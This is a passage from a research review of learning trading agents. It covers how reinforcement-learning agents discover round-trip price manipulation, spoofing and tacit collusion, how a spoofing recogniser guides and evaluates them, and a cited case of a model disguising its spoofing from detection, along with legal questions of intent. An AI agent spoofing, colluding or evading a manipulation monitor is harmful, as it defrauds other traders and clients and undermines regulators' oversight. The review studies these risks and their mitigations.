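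The trader's final cash is minus the sum of each quantity times its price. Each price consists of the starting price, the permanent impact of all earlier trades, some noise and the temporary impact. The starting price drops out because the quantities add up to zero, and for a schedule fixed in advance the noise averages zero. That leaves the effect of each trade on the price of all later ones. Let qₜ be the trader's holding after step t. The later trades must add up to −qₜ, since the trader finishes with nothing, so

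E[X] = Σ f(vₜ) qₜ − a Σ vₜ²

The first sum adds up how much each trade, by moving the price, changes the value of what the trader holds just afterwards. A purchase raises the value of the holding, and a sale lowers the value of what remains. The second sum is the cost of temporary impact, which the trader always pays.

With linear impact, the first sum equals (θ/2) Σ vₜ² whatever the order of the trades, because vₜqₜ = ½(qₜ² − qₜ₋₁² + vₜ²) and the squared holdings cancel over a round trip. The expected cash is then (θ/2 − a) Σ vₜ². If a > θ/2, every round trip loses money on average, however the trades are timed.

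When price impact is concave, many small purchases push the price up further than a few large sales of the same total quantity push it down. A trader can therefore gain by buying slowly and selling faster, or by selling slowly and buying back faster.

Take the values that Tsaknaki and colleagues use: 21 steps, δ = 0.1, θ = 0.0001 and a = 0.0003. Suppose the trader makes 14 equal purchases and then 7 equal sales, each twice as large as a purchase. The most profitable size for a purchase works out at 0.226. Price changes in this table are in units of 0.0001:

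| | 14 purchases | 7 sales |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each | 0.226 | 0.451 |
| Price change from each | +0.86 | −0.92 |
| Total price change | +12.1 | −6.5 |
| Average price, relative to the start | +6.28 | +7.94 |

Each sale is twice as large as a purchase but moves the price only 7% further. The trader sells 3.16 units for an average of 0.000166 more per unit than it paid, for an expected profit of about 0.0005. With linear impact and the same coefficients, these trades would lose about the same amount.

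The best two-speed schedule has 18 purchases of 0.184 and three sales of 1.10, and earns about 0.0010. But the profit depends heavily on how concave the impact is. With an exponent of 0.5 instead of 0.1, the best two-speed schedule earns about 5% as much.

### Can a learning agent find it?

Tsaknaki and colleagues trained an actor-critic agent in this market for 500 episodes. Its inputs were the time, its holding and the price, with no information about the impact formula. They compared it with a conventional method that was given the correct formula but not the coefficients. This method estimated the coefficients from 500 simulated orders, each traded on an even schedule, and then calculated the best round trip for those estimates. A second version used 5,000 orders.

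The table gives average cash over 1,000 test episodes, in units of 0.0001. The results for the estimated model are also averaged over 100 repetitions of the whole procedure. The last column is for the two-speed schedule calculated from the true coefficients.

| Volatility per step | Learner, 500 episodes | Estimated model, 500 orders | Estimated model, 5,000 orders | True coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
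| Low (0.0020) | 5 | −1,071 | 13 | 13 |
| Middle (0.0030) | 5 | −2,562 | 1 | 14 |
| High (0.0168) | 11 | −5,942 | −4,082 | 32 |

With the same amount of data, the learner made a small, statistically significant profit at low and middle volatility, while the estimated model lost heavily. With ten times as much data, the estimated model won at low volatility. At middle volatility it roughly broke even, and its result differed significantly from zero in only 5% of repetitions, about what chance would produce. At high volatility no method made a significant profit, even with the true coefficients.

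The estimated model failed because noise made the coefficients hard to measure. At middle volatility, estimates from 500 orders averaged 0.79 for an exponent whose true value was 0.1. The heavy losses probably come from repetitions where the estimate of temporary impact was too low, which led to far too much trading. The learner adjusted its trades directly in response to the cash they brought in, so it didn't need to estimate the coefficients.

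These profits come from unusually quiet markets. Tsaknaki and colleagues based their high volatility level on Microsoft shares in April 2018, and the other two levels are between a fifth and an eighth of that. The learner's figures also seem to come from a single trained policy, so they don't show how much the outcome varies between training runs.

The agent also had less to discover than the paper's title suggests. It learned to buy in each of the first 20 steps and sell everything in the last, but the rules forced that last sale. Its reward for each step was the price times the quantity bought, minus temporary impact, and this formula favours buying at every step. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed the sign of the price-times-quantity term, the agent sold first instead. The pattern of slow buying followed by fast selling therefore came largely from the design of the experiment.

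The agent had to learn how much to buy. With equal purchases, a schedule of this shape makes money only if each purchase is smaller than about 0.14, and the agent could choose any size up to 15. The best size is about 0.07, which earns 0.0005, about what the agent earned. Finding the profitable range without knowing the formula is an achievement, though a narrower one than inventing the strategy.

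The market model used by Tsaknaki and colleagues allowed manipulation from the start. They state that learning doesn't create manipulation where none is possible. With linear permanent impact and the same coefficients, every strategy their agent could have found would have lost money.

This is a practical problem for anyone who trains agents in a simulator. If the simulated impact is concave and never fades, an agent may learn round trips that would fail on a real exchange, or that would work there and draw a regulator's attention. The neural order-book models in the previous section are obvious candidates for this problem, because their impact mostly failed to fade. A developer can search a simulator for profitable round trips before training an agent in it.

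### Spoofing when the designer supplies the abusive actions

A round trip of this kind moves the price through real trades. Spoofing relies on orders the spoofer does not intend to execute, so it needs other traders who treat the order book as a guide to supply and demand. In the spoofing simulations of Gu and colleagues (2024), some traders ignore the book and others use it to predict prices, so spoofing can mislead only the second group.

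*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015), the earliest of the learning studies, defined all of the agent's actions in advance, including the manipulative ones. It represented an investor's progress toward a target as moves on a small grid, where a blocked square stood for a contract that was hard to trade. The investor could take four honest actions, take four manipulative ones or do nothing. A manipulative action could move the obstacle out of the way.

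They calculated the optimal policy exactly with value iteration, a standard method. When honest and manipulative actions cost the same, spoofing was optimal in most states, though usually tied with an honest action. From one square, a spoofer reached the target in two moves and an honest trader in four. When they raised the cost of each manipulative action from 1 to 4.53, to represent a fine, only honest actions remained optimal. Spoofing remained part of the optimal policy even when it moved the obstacle only 10% of the time.

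This shows when an abusive action is profitable if the agent is given it ready-made, but not whether an agent would assemble one from ordinary orders. Both the effect of spoofing on the market and the certainty of the fine were assumptions.

Cartea (2020) reached a similar conclusion about a human investor who plans to spoof while selling a holding. The investor weighs the extra revenue against the expected fine, spoofs less as that fine grows, and stops if it is large enough. A fine can influence a learning agent in the same way only if it enters the agent's reward, so a penalty that only reaches the firm's legal department two years later does not change what the agent learns.

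### Spoofing that an agent found by itself

Byrd wanted to know whether an honest developer could produce a spoofing agent by accident. Besides the learning agent, the simulated market had ten traders that predicted short-term price moves from order-book imbalance and a thousand that traded on private estimates of the share's value.

The agent used Q-learning. It observed a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it held shares or had orders waiting. It could buy immediately, sell, leave buy orders in the book, cancel them or do nothing. Its reward was the profit on each completed position, minus a small charge for every message to the exchange. Byrd trained it for ten simulated days and tested it on ten more.

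Byrd trained a neural network, the recogniser, to score how closely a sequence of 20 orders and cancellations resembled spoofing, from 0 to 1. The training data was 2.6 million simulated sequences, about 3% of them from a spoofing program Byrd had written by hand. Byrd then used the recogniser to guide the agent in two ways. One version multiplied the reward for a profitable position by one minus the score, so a $100 gain with a score of 0.8 counted as $20. The other scored each possible action before the agent chose, and made the suspicious ones less likely.

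These are average results in dollars per day. The last column averages the results of nine of the ten traders who read the order book, excluding the one nearest the exchange.

| Policy | Recogniser's score | Agent's profit | Profit of each order-book reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest rules written by hand | 0.000 | 517 | −1,654 |
| Spoofing rules written by hand | 0.842 | 48,627 | −158,853 |
| Learner that cannot leave or cancel orders | 0.000 | 405 | −1,776 |
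| Learner with all actions | 0.755 | 61,764 | −756,587 |
| The same, guided through its actions | 0.043 | 21,871 | −83,964 |
| The same, guided through its reward | 0.072 | 19,987 | −86,130 |

The learner that was allowed all actions discovered spoofing without being told to, and earned more than the hand-written spoofer. It also had rare but very large losses, which Byrd attributes to decoy orders being filled by accident. A firm that cared only about its own money might therefore still want to prevent spoofing.

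Together, the ten order-book readers lost about seven million dollars a day, and the spoofing agent received less than 1% of it. The rest went to the thousand traders who ignored the book and happened to be on the profitable side of the trades. A fine equal to the agent's profit would cover very little of the damage.

Before training the agent, Byrd wrote a spoofing policy by hand, using the same kinds of observations and actions, to check that spoofing was possible. The agent discovered spoofing without seeing that policy, but it had all the observations and actions it needed, in a market with ten traders who never learned and could be fooled repeatedly. Removing its ability to leave and cancel orders prevented spoofing completely. That safeguard works well for an agent that doesn't need those actions, but a market maker can't work without them.

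Byrd concludes that the guided agents stayed profitable without learning to spoof. The table gives some reason to doubt this. The guided agents earned about 40 times as much as the honest rules, and the order-book readers still lost about 50 times as much to them as to those rules. Either the agents found a very profitable honest strategy that also hurts the order-book readers, or they still manipulate the market in some ways that the recogniser scores as harmless. We can't tell which from this experiment, because the same recogniser was used to guide the agents and to evaluate them.

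Byrd acknowledges that this kind of guidance inhibits only behaviour the recogniser has learned to detect. The recogniser was almost perfect on simulated data, but it had learned from a single spoofing program. It could do nearly as well using only which messages placed orders and which cancelled them, so the simulated honest traders must have behaved very differently from the spoofer. Real market makers, however, cancel orders constantly. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) also describes a study in which a model learned to disguise its spoofing as legitimate market making. Independent evidence would have to come from a recogniser that was not used in training, or from measuring other traders' losses directly.

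### When any good learner would manipulate

*Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, 2023) works out the best policy instead of training one agent and watching it. If that policy manipulates the order book, any algorithm that finds it will manipulate too.

The market maker observes its inventory and whether the order book is buy-heavy, sell-heavy or neutral. It can place a small or large limit order on either side, send a market order or do nothing. Its reward is the change in its wealth minus a quadratic inventory penalty, φQ², as in the section on reward. Manipulation appears only in a sequence of actions, when a large order on one side tilts the book and the market maker then uses the tilt to trade on the other.

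The market maker can gain from this because a limit order is more likely to trade when the book is heavier on the opposite side. In Nasdaq data for April 2023, an offer to sell Amazon shares at the best price traded within five seconds 57% of the time when the book was buy-heavy and 42% of the time when it was sell-heavy. For Cisco, the figures were 18% and 7%.

For all six stocks they examined, Cartea and colleagues found a range of inventory penalties for which the best policy manipulates the order book. Manipulation isn't always worthwhile, because the large order might trade and leave the market maker with more inventory to get rid of. It is worthwhile more often when the market maker is willing to hold more inventory, and never when the penalty φ is large enough. An inventory penalty that a designer adds to limit losses can therefore also discourage manipulation. A narrower spread also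 discourages it, because a completed pair of trades then earns less. When two such market makers learned at the same time, their algorithms could learn to coordinate their spoofing.

García Arenas (2025), in *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, developed the model further and separated two motives that the earlier paper had both called spoofing. In some states, the market maker's expected total reward is higher if its large order trades, because it can then quickly complete a profitable round trip. García Arenas uses the word spoofing only for states in which the expected total reward is higher if the order doesn't trade.

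In the model, at most one unit of a large order trades, so a large order brings the same immediate reward as a small one. The market maker's only reason to prefer a large order is its effect on the book. This makes manipulation easy to identify in the model, but it also makes a large order less risky than it would be on an exchange, where the whole order might trade.

Concluding from Nasdaq data that algorithms "will learn" to manipulate requires two more assumptions. One is that the algorithm finds the best policy, which the cryptocurrency experiment in the previous section shows is far from guaranteed. The other is that traders react to a planted order as they do to a genuine imbalance. A book often becomes buy-heavy because many people want to buy, and their demand would make a sell order trade sooner even if no one reacted to the imbalance. The data show that imbalance and quick trades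 go together, but not how much of the effect a single order could produce. The model also leaves out fines, and other traders never learn to distrust large orders that keep disappearing.

*The Agentic Regulator* concludes from studies like these that spoofing by agents "arises often", which is too strong a claim about real markets. The researchers chose or built markets where spoofing was possible, usually because they wanted to study it. Their results are good evidence that a reward based on profit gives no protection against spoofing when the opportunity exists, but much weaker evidence of how often that opportunity exists.

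### Misleading others with real trades

A ban on orders that the trader intends to cancel would not cover other ways to mislead traders. Deng and He, in *Strategic trading and manipulation*, simulated a market where every trader used Q-learning. Informed traders knew the share's current value, while uninformed traders knew only an earlier one. The uninformed traders learned to follow the trend, so they were more likely to buy after someone else bought.

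The informed traders learned to exploit this. When they expected the price to reverse, they sometimes bought immediately instead of placing a patient order as they normally would. The purchase drew in trend-followers, whose buying made it easier for informed traders to sell afterwards. Deng and He call the strategy collusive as well as manipulative, because the trader who bought first gave up some profit and informed traders who arrived later benefited.

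Every misleading order in this strategy was a real trade, so a recogniser that looks for suspicious cancellations would find nothing. The purchase also looks ordinary, and only the trader's reason for making it is different.

### Whose intent?

Tsaknaki and colleagues note, citing legal and ethical work by Azzutti and colleagues and by Wellman and Rajan, that trading agents challenge rules designed around human intent. For spoofing, the argument goes like this:

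1. The offence requires an intent to cancel the order before it trades.
2. A learned policy has no intentions.
3. Its developer intended only to make a profit and did not foresee the spoofing.

So nobody has committed the offence, although a human who placed the same orders for the same effect would have.

The US ban quoted above has the strictest intent requirement, but García Arenas points out that it applies only to commodities markets. The CFTC has also said in guidance that "reckless trading, practices, or conduct" is not a spoofing violation. Byrd infers that accidental spoofing by a learning agent may not currently be a violation either.

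It is less obvious that a policy lacks the relevant kind of intent. A table of action values contains no thoughts about deceiving anyone, but the statute refers to an intent to cancel, not to deceive. García Arenas's comparison comes surprisingly close to showing that intent, because the agent places an order even though its own values are higher if the order doesn't trade. The comparison isn't enough by itself, since a market maker with too much inventory may keep a lawful buy order in the book while hoping it won't trade. Even if a court accepted the comparison as evidence of intent, it couldn't punish the table, so it would still have to decide whether the intent belongs to the firm.

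Each published experiment makes it harder for a developer to claim that they did not foresee the spoofing. A developer who rewards an agent only for profit, lets it place and cancel orders, and trains it among traders who react to the order book has recreated the conditions of Byrd's study. Cartea and colleagues report that the OECD and the Dutch markets regulator have both warned about algorithms learning to manipulate. Once the pattern appears in a firm's own records, the firm can hardly claim that it did not foresee further spoofing.

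One response is to hold the developer liable for recklessness, or knowing of the risk and taking it anyway. This fits the case well, but under the CFTC's guidance, recklessness is not enough to establish spoofing. Rule 180.1, a separate CFTC rule against fraud and manipulation, does cover reckless conduct, but it requires a manipulative or deceptive scheme, and a pattern of cancelled orders might not qualify.

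Another approach is to make firms responsible for supervising their algorithms, so that a regulator can punish a firm for inadequate testing without proving intent. Cartea and colleagues point to two EU technical standards, RTS 6 and RTS 7, which require firms to test that their algorithms don't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading. In the United States, people who develop trading algorithms must register as securities traders, which brings them under the rules of the industry's self-regulator, FINRA. Rules on market access add further duties.

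Such a duty is useful only if the tests can detect harm to other traders. A firm could train an agent in a reactive simulator, test it on replayed historical orders, which don't react to the agent, and truthfully report that the test found no effect on other traders. A useful test needs simulated traders who read the order book, and it should measure their losses, as Byrd's tables do.

The third reply is to define the offence by its effects. The EU's 2014 Market Abuse Regulation does this in part. It counts an order as manipulation if the order gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and this part of the definition doesn't mention intent. Such a rule could also cover Deng and He's real trades, which a ban on cancelled orders would miss.

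But honest trades can mislead people too. If a fund sells a large holding because its investors want their money back, other traders may wrongly conclude that it has bad news about the company. The EU regulation therefore makes an exception for a trader who can show legitimate reasons and who followed a market practice that the regulator accepts. To use this defence, a firm with a learned policy has to explain why the policy placed an order. Saying that the order had the highest estimated value would not distinguish it from a decoy, because the same would be true of the decoys that the agent in Byrd's experiment learned to prefer.

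## Memory in the state and cooperation between execution agents

Two firms that sell the same share at the same time push down each other's price. Koulouris and Campajola found that learning agents in this position may come to sell at a pace that suits both, depending on whether they remember earlier prices and trades.

With two sellers, an outcome is supra-competitive only if both have a lower shortfall than at the Nash benchmark. If only one does, it has probably gained at the other's expense. The definition covers only results, so agents can meet it without any agreement, or by accident.

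### A prisoner's dilemma in ten slices

In Koulouris and Campajola's game, each agent sells 100 shares in ten slices, starting from a price of 10 dollars. Permanent impact is κ = 0.001 and temporary impact is a = 0.002, and both depend on the two agents' combined sales. If one agent sells xₜ in slice t and the other sells yₜ, the first agent's shortfall without noise is

C = κ Σ xₜ(Xₜ₋₁ + Yₜ₋₁) + a Σ xₜ(xₜ + yₜ)

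where Xₜ₋₁ and Yₜ₋₁ are the amounts the two agents sold in earlier slices. When both follow the same schedule, this becomes

C = 10 + 0.003 Σ xₜ².

The sum of squares is smallest for equal sales of ten shares, which cost each agent 13.00 dollars. Koulouris and Campajola's Nash schedule starts with 18.9 shares, then 16.0, and falls to 4.2 in the last slice. If both agents follow it, each pays 13.66. The table gives one agent's cost in dollars for each combination of the two schedules:

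| | Other sells evenly | Other follows the Nash schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sells evenly | 13.00 | 14.31 |
| Agent follows the Nash schedule | 12.01 | 13.66 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Selling early saves an agent 99 cents if the other sells evenly and about 67 cents if the other also sells early. But if both sell early, each pays 66 cents more than if both had sold evenly. Taking turns at selling early would cost them an average of 13.16 dollars each, which is also more than if both sold evenly. The extra 66 cents is small relative to a holding worth 1,000 dollars, but it is 5% of the cost of selling it.

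People often cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma because each can punish the other later. Here the deadline prevents that. Each agent must sell whatever it has left in the tenth slice, so it can't use that slice to punish the other. This means neither agent can be punished for its ninth sale, and the same reasoning applies to the eighth, and so on back to the first. This leaves only one equilibrium, in which each agent's sales depend only on the time and the two inventories. In theory, then, remembering how the episode unfolded should make no difference.

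### Four kinds of agent

Koulouris and Campajola began with agents that choose a complete schedule before the episode starts, so they can't react to anything during it. Each agent tried small changes to its schedule, estimated how these affected its reward, and adjusted the schedule accordingly. These agents settled close to the Nash schedule.

The other three kinds were double deep Q-networks that chose each sale as the episode went on. For each kind, the researchers trained ten separate pairs and tested each pair on 500 episodes, with almost no price noise.

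The baseline agents saw the current price, their own inventory and the time. To find out which inputs mattered, Koulouris and Campajola used integrated gradients. This method gradually moves the inputs from a reference situation (here the start of the episode) to another and adds up how much each input changes the network's value estimate. In the training run they show, price soon contributed almost nothing, and inventory and time accounted for nearly all of the change, so the agents were in effect trading on a schedule.

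The researchers then built a network with extra connections that gave the price more influence. The price now affected the agents' estimates, but the agents' costs mostly stayed near the benchmark.

The memory agents also received their own past sales and every price since the start of the episode. A Transformer, a network that can relate any two points in a sequence, processed this history. These agents began close to the Nash schedule and then sold more slowly. In many pairs, both agents ended up with costs below the benchmark.

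| Agents | Training episodes per pair | Share of training episodes that were supra-competitive | Costs in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10,000 | Around or below 25% in most pairs | Close to the benchmark |
| More attention to price | 20,000 | Mostly below 25%, with brief peaks | Mostly close, a few pairs below |
| Memory | 10,000 | Rising in most pairs, often well above 25% | Many pairs below |

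Koulouris and Campajola plotted the shares as moving averages over 20 episodes and gave no overall percentages. They took 25% as the level expected by chance, since two agents can each be above or below the benchmark, which makes four combinations. That level is probably too high, because one agent's gain is often the other's loss, so both would be below the benchmark less often. Even a share near 25% could therefore be a sign of some cooperation. The training episodes also include random actions, so the test results are better evidence of what the agents learned.

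Test results clearly changed when the agents had memory. But the memory agents also had a different network, and no experiment gave that network a blank history, so some of the change could come from a network that learns better. Training for up to 60,000 episodes didn't bring the memory agents to the even schedule or back to the benchmark.

### The wrong benchmark

Koulouris and Campajola also trained the agents with fixed schedules in a market where an agent's temporary impact depends only on its own sales. Selling evenly costs 11.00 there, and the Nash benchmark they use for that market costs 11.47. The agents' costs were below that benchmark, and their schedules almost matched the Nash schedule of the original market, which costs 11.22 under the new rule. Koulouris and Campajola concluded that the agents beat the benchmark by behaving as if the original market's competitive schedule still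 applied, not by discovering cooperation.

They attribute this to limited information, since the rule for temporary impact changes what the agents earn but not how prices and inventories develop. That explanation isn't entirely convincing, because the agents learn from what they earn. When the researchers made one agent follow the original Nash schedule, the other learned the same schedule, even though it could have lowered its shortfall by selling about 29 shares in the first slice instead of 19.

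The reward may be part of the answer. As the paper states it, the reward for the Q-network agents subtracts the cost of an agent's own temporary impact twice, so it favours slower selling than the shortfall alone would. With that reward, the best reply to the fixed schedule would have been nearly the same schedule. This doesn't explain everything, because the same reward should also have slowed the schedule agents in the original market, where they stayed near the benchmark.

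The double charge matters more for the memory result. So does the origin of the 13.66 benchmark, which comes from a game with continuous trading whose solution Koulouris and Campajola cut into ten slices. Solving the ten-slice game directly gives different values:

| What both agents do | First sale (shares) | Cost to each (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Sell evenly | 10.0 | 13.00 |
| Compete for the reward with the double charge, on fixed schedules | 16.1 | 13.34 |
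| Follow Koulouris and Campajola's Nash schedule | 18.9 | 13.66 |
| Compete on shortfall, on fixed schedules | 22.4 | 14.14 |
| Compete on shortfall, reacting to each other | 27.3 | 14.90 |

Two agents that competed perfectly for the reward with the double charge would pay 13.34 on fixed schedules, or about 13.44 if they could react to each other. Both figures are below the 13.66 benchmark, so either would count as supra-competitive. The memory agents' costs also fell between 13.00 and 13.66, so they may have learned to compete for their actual reward more successfully than the baseline agents did. The experiment is good evidence that changing the state and network changed the outcome, but much weaker evidence that the agents cooperated.

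The last two rows of the table differ because of what each agent assumes about the other. In an open-loop equilibrium, each agent treats the other's schedule as fixed, while in a closed-loop equilibrium, each accounts for how the other will react. In this game, a competitive agent that can react sells less when the other has less left to sell. Each agent therefore has another reason to sell early, because doing so slows the other down, and both incur higher costs.

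Allowing for traders' reactions to each other can also make the equilibrium more cooperative rather than less. *Closed-Loop Nash Competition for Liquidity* (Micheli, Muhle-Karbe and Neuman, 2021) finds a slight shift toward cooperation among traders who follow the same forecast and have only temporary price impact. Researchers therefore can't assume that the open-loop benchmark is stricter than the closed-loop one, or that the two are close.

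### Do the agents punish each other?

The same researchers' follow-up, *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, drops the double charge and uses the closed-loop benchmark of about 14.90. Its ten pairs of memory agents each trained for 40,000 episodes with an actor-critic method, and every pair beat the benchmark. That alone doesn't prove cooperation, because competitive agents that ignored each other's reactions would pay 14.14 and beat it too.

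The follow-up therefore tested what happens when one agent breaks the pattern. The researchers first trained a new agent against a fixed copy of the average learned schedule, and it learned to reduce its selling costs at the other's expense. They then made one of the original agents make the same first sale as the new agent and let it choose freely afterwards. The other original agent responded by selling slightly more in slices two to five, which lowered the price while the first agent still had shares to sell. In all 10,000 paired tests, this response cost the first agent more than it had gained by deviating.

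This is better evidence of cooperation than the costs alone. A competitive agent in the closed-loop equilibrium would respond to the other's early selling in the opposite way, cutting its next sale by about 0.14 shares for every extra share the other has sold. The researchers also sampled schedules close to the punishing agent's and found some that would have earned it more and hurt the other agent less.

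However, the punishment was small, changing each sale by less than about a tenth of a share when the average sale is ten shares. Such a precise response may depend on there being almost no noise, and the experiment covers only one kind of deviation.

Work on learned pricing gives another reason for caution. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, studied Q-learning sellers that kept prices high and seemed to punish undercutting. They concluded that the punishment deterred only deviations that no optimiser would choose. When they paired agents from separate training runs, coordination fell by 80%. The execution study partly avoids the first problem because the deviation it tests is the start of a profitable schedule, but it tests agents only with the partners they trained with. Competing firms would normally train their agents separately, so a test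 with unfamiliar partners would be more relevant unless the firms bought their agents from the same developer.

### Would removing memory make the agents safe?

Even if memory enables cooperation, a firm or regulator might not prevent supra-competitive outcomes by banning it, because an earlier experiment found them without memory. Lillo and Macrì (2024), in *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game*, gave two double deep Q-learning agents only the time, the price and their own inventory. They trained 20 pairs for 5,000 episodes each and tested them on 2,500 more, at three levels of price noise.

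With almost no noise, most pairs did better than the benchmark on average, and many came close to the cost of selling evenly. With more noise, about half the pairs did better than the benchmark. In most of the others, one agent sold faster and paid less than the benchmark while the other paid more. Agents that trained at one noise level and traded at another still mostly reached supra-competitive outcomes.

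Koulouris and Campajola's baseline agents had the same inputs as Lillo and Macrì's but stayed near their benchmark. The two experiments differ in several ways. In Lillo and Macrì's market, temporary impact depended only on an agent's own sales, and the agents traded one after the other in random order. The agents' random exploration also centred on the even schedule, which could have steered them toward cooperation. When Lillo and Macrì centred exploration on the Nash schedule instead, the agents still sold almost evenly on average, so exploration probably isn't the whole explanation.

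The benchmark was also wrong for this market, because it came from a model in which temporary impact depends on both agents' sales, whereas here it depends only on each agent's own. The mistake makes the result stronger, because competitive agents in this market would sell earlier and incur higher trading costs, so the correct benchmark would have been easier to beat. The agents could also compete when they had to, since when one followed the Nash schedule throughout, the other learned to match it.

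Lillo and Macrì did not call the result collusion, because they hadn't tested whether the agents punished deviations. But they warned that slower selling means the price takes longer to reflect what the sellers know, which could hurt other traders.

Memory may be unnecessary because the price already contains much of the same information. Suppose an agent has sold 45 shares after three slices and the mid-price has fallen from 10.000 to 9.915. With κ = 0.001 and no noise, the two agents must have sold 85 shares between them, so the other has sold 40. An agent without memory could still punish the other by selling faster whenever the other has sold too much.

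Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, study how an agent's environment can serve as memory. They call an observation an artifact if it shows with certainty that some other observation came before it, as a folded page corner shows where a reader stopped. They prove that an agent whose history contains an artifact can drop at least one earlier observation without losing any information about the next observation. In their navigation experiments, agents that could see a path on the ground needed smaller networks to perform as well as agents that couldn't. A noisy price wouldn't meet their definition, but it can still be informative about earlier observations.

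The current price doesn't show when the other agent sold its 40 shares. It might have sold 20, 10 and 10, or 10, 10 and 20. The timing doesn't affect later costs in the game, because permanent impact depends only on the total and temporary impact has already passed. It matters only if the other agent's future behaviour depends on it. Noise makes even the total uncertain. At Lillo and Macrì's highest noise level, a typical random price move in one slice is as large as the impact of a ten-share sale.

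An agent's own inventory is less informative by itself, because it shows how much that agent has sold but nothing about the other agent unless it also sees the price. Removing the price as well would make punishment within an episode much harder, but it might not prevent cooperation that developed during training. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes a theoretical result by Dolgopolov that Q-learning agents with no memory can end up cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma if they use one common exploration rule and learn fast enough. An agent that keeps learning after deployment also carries information between episodes in its network's weights, even if the designer removes every past price from its inputs.

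Removing memory can also make an agent trade worse. An agent in the simple game doesn't need memory to compete, but in real markets, recent events help an agent trade well for reasons unrelated to cooperation. For example, the execution agents on Nasdaq data described earlier cut their costs further when they also saw recent trades.

A designer could instead keep the memory and discourage retaliation. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, penalize an agent for acting differently after its rival deviates than after its rival cooperates. They reduce its reward by a multiple of the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between its action probabilities in the two cases. If an agent raises its price 90% of the time after cooperation and 30% of the time after a deviation, and otherwise lowers it,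 the distance is 0.6. The penalty substantially reduced collusion in their pricing and production games.

Their method doesn't transfer directly to execution. In the games they study, the same situation repeats every round, so a competitive agent has no need to react to its rival's last move and incurs no penalty. An execution agent's inventory carries over from one slice to the next, so even a competitive agent should react when the other sells early. A penalty on every reaction would therefore punish good trading too. A narrower penalty could apply only when an agent sells more after the other's early sale, since the competitive response in this game is to sell less.

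The competitive response is harder to identify on a real exchange because price impact depends on how market makers adapt, as it did in Cheridito and colleagues' simulations. If market makers lower their bids when they notice two large sellers, an agent might have a good competitive reason to sell faster.

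## Collusion: profits above the competitive level without an agreement

The execution agents in the previous section were obliged to sell their shares. Agents that trade for profit can also hold back together, but economists and competition lawyers differ on when this is collusion. For economists, competitors collude when they keep their profits above the competitive level through reward and punishment. Each holds back as long as the others do, and stops if one of them does not. Under competition law, the test is whether there was an agreement.

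Suppose two dealers sell the same bond. Clients buy 10,000 bonds a day from the dealer with the smaller markup, or half from each if the markups are equal. If both charge four cents, each earns 200 dollars a day. If one cuts its markup to three cents, it makes all the sales and earns 300 dollars that day. But suppose both dealers respond to any cut by charging one cent for the next two days. The dealer that made the cut then earns 300 + 50 + 50 = 400 dollars over three days, instead of the 600 it would have earned by staying at four cents, so neither dealer cuts.

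The clients pay four cents instead of one whether the dealers arranged this by phone or each arrived at it by watching the other's posted prices. Arranging it by phone is illegal. If the dealers only watched each other's prices, a court would find no agreement, but an economist would still call it collusion, usually "tacit" collusion.

Human traders may have done something similar. *Algorithmic Collusion in Electronic Markets* (2022) cites a 1994 finding by Christie and Schultz that market makers avoided quotes in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the spread at 25 cents or more. Many people took this as evidence of tacit collusion.

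### The dispute over the word

The best-known study of such behaviour among trading agents is *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* by Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025). They report that learning agents sustained collusive profits without "agreement, communication, or intent". They explain that this is awkward for regulators because antitrust enforcement looks for communication or shared intent, since people usually need to communicate to keep collusion going.

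In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects that collusion means a secret agreement and connotes wrongdoing, and argues that there can be neither without agreement or intent. Brown is right about the everyday meaning, and the legal meaning is close to it. But economists have for decades used a wider meaning that doesn't require an agreement, and the theory behind the Wharton paper dates from 1984.

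Press coverage made the confusion worse. Bloomberg Law's *Wharton Experiment Finds ‘Dumb’ AI Bots Collude to Rig Markets* (2025) described "price-fixing cartels", although the agents in the experiment choose quantities and a market maker sets the price.

Goldstein told Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Artificial stupidity’ made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised*, that looking for communication is the wrong approach with algorithms, because the researchers wrote the code and know it contains nothing about colluding. This explains why a regulator who looks only for messages between traders would find nothing, though it doesn't answer Brown's point about the word.

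### Two informed speculators

Dou and colleagues adapted a 1985 model by Albert Kyle, in which a trader with private information hides among people who trade for other reasons. Each period goes as follows:

1. A new short-lived asset appears, such as an option about to expire. Its value v is random, with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Two informed speculators learn v exactly, and each chooses an order x.
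3. A noise trader, who knows nothing about v, submits a random order with average zero and standard deviation σᵤ.
4. A market maker sees only the total of these orders and sets the price p. It balances the cost of holding inventory against the cost of mispricing the asset, using estimates from the last 10,000 periods.
5. Other investors, whom the paper calls information-insensitive, buy when the price is below 1 and sell when it is above. They stand for retail traders who bet on price reversals and for institutions that hedge. A parameter ξ sets how strongly they respond to the price.
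6. Each speculator receives its profit, (v − p)x, as its reward.

Each of the two speculators is a Q-learning agent that stores its action values in a table. It observes the current value, the previous value and the previous price, but not the other speculator's orders. With 10 possible current values, 10 possible previous values, 31 price levels and 15 order sizes, each table has 46,500 entries. The step size α is 0.01, the discount factor is 0.95, and random exploration fades out over time. Dou and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times and stopped a run only when neither agent's strategy had changed for a million periods.

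In the main experiments ξ is 500, which means that each unit bought raises the price by about 0.002. Suppose the asset is worth 2. The model then gives these results, leaving out the noise trader:

| Orders of the two speculators | Price | First one's profit | Second one's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 and 125 | 1.50 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| 167 and 125 | 1.58 | 69.4 | 52.1 |
| 167 and 167 | 1.67 | 55.6 | 55.6 |

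The first row shows what a perfect cartel would do, and the last row shows the Nash benchmark. Buying less keeps the price low, which helps both speculators, but each could profit by buying more while the other holds back.

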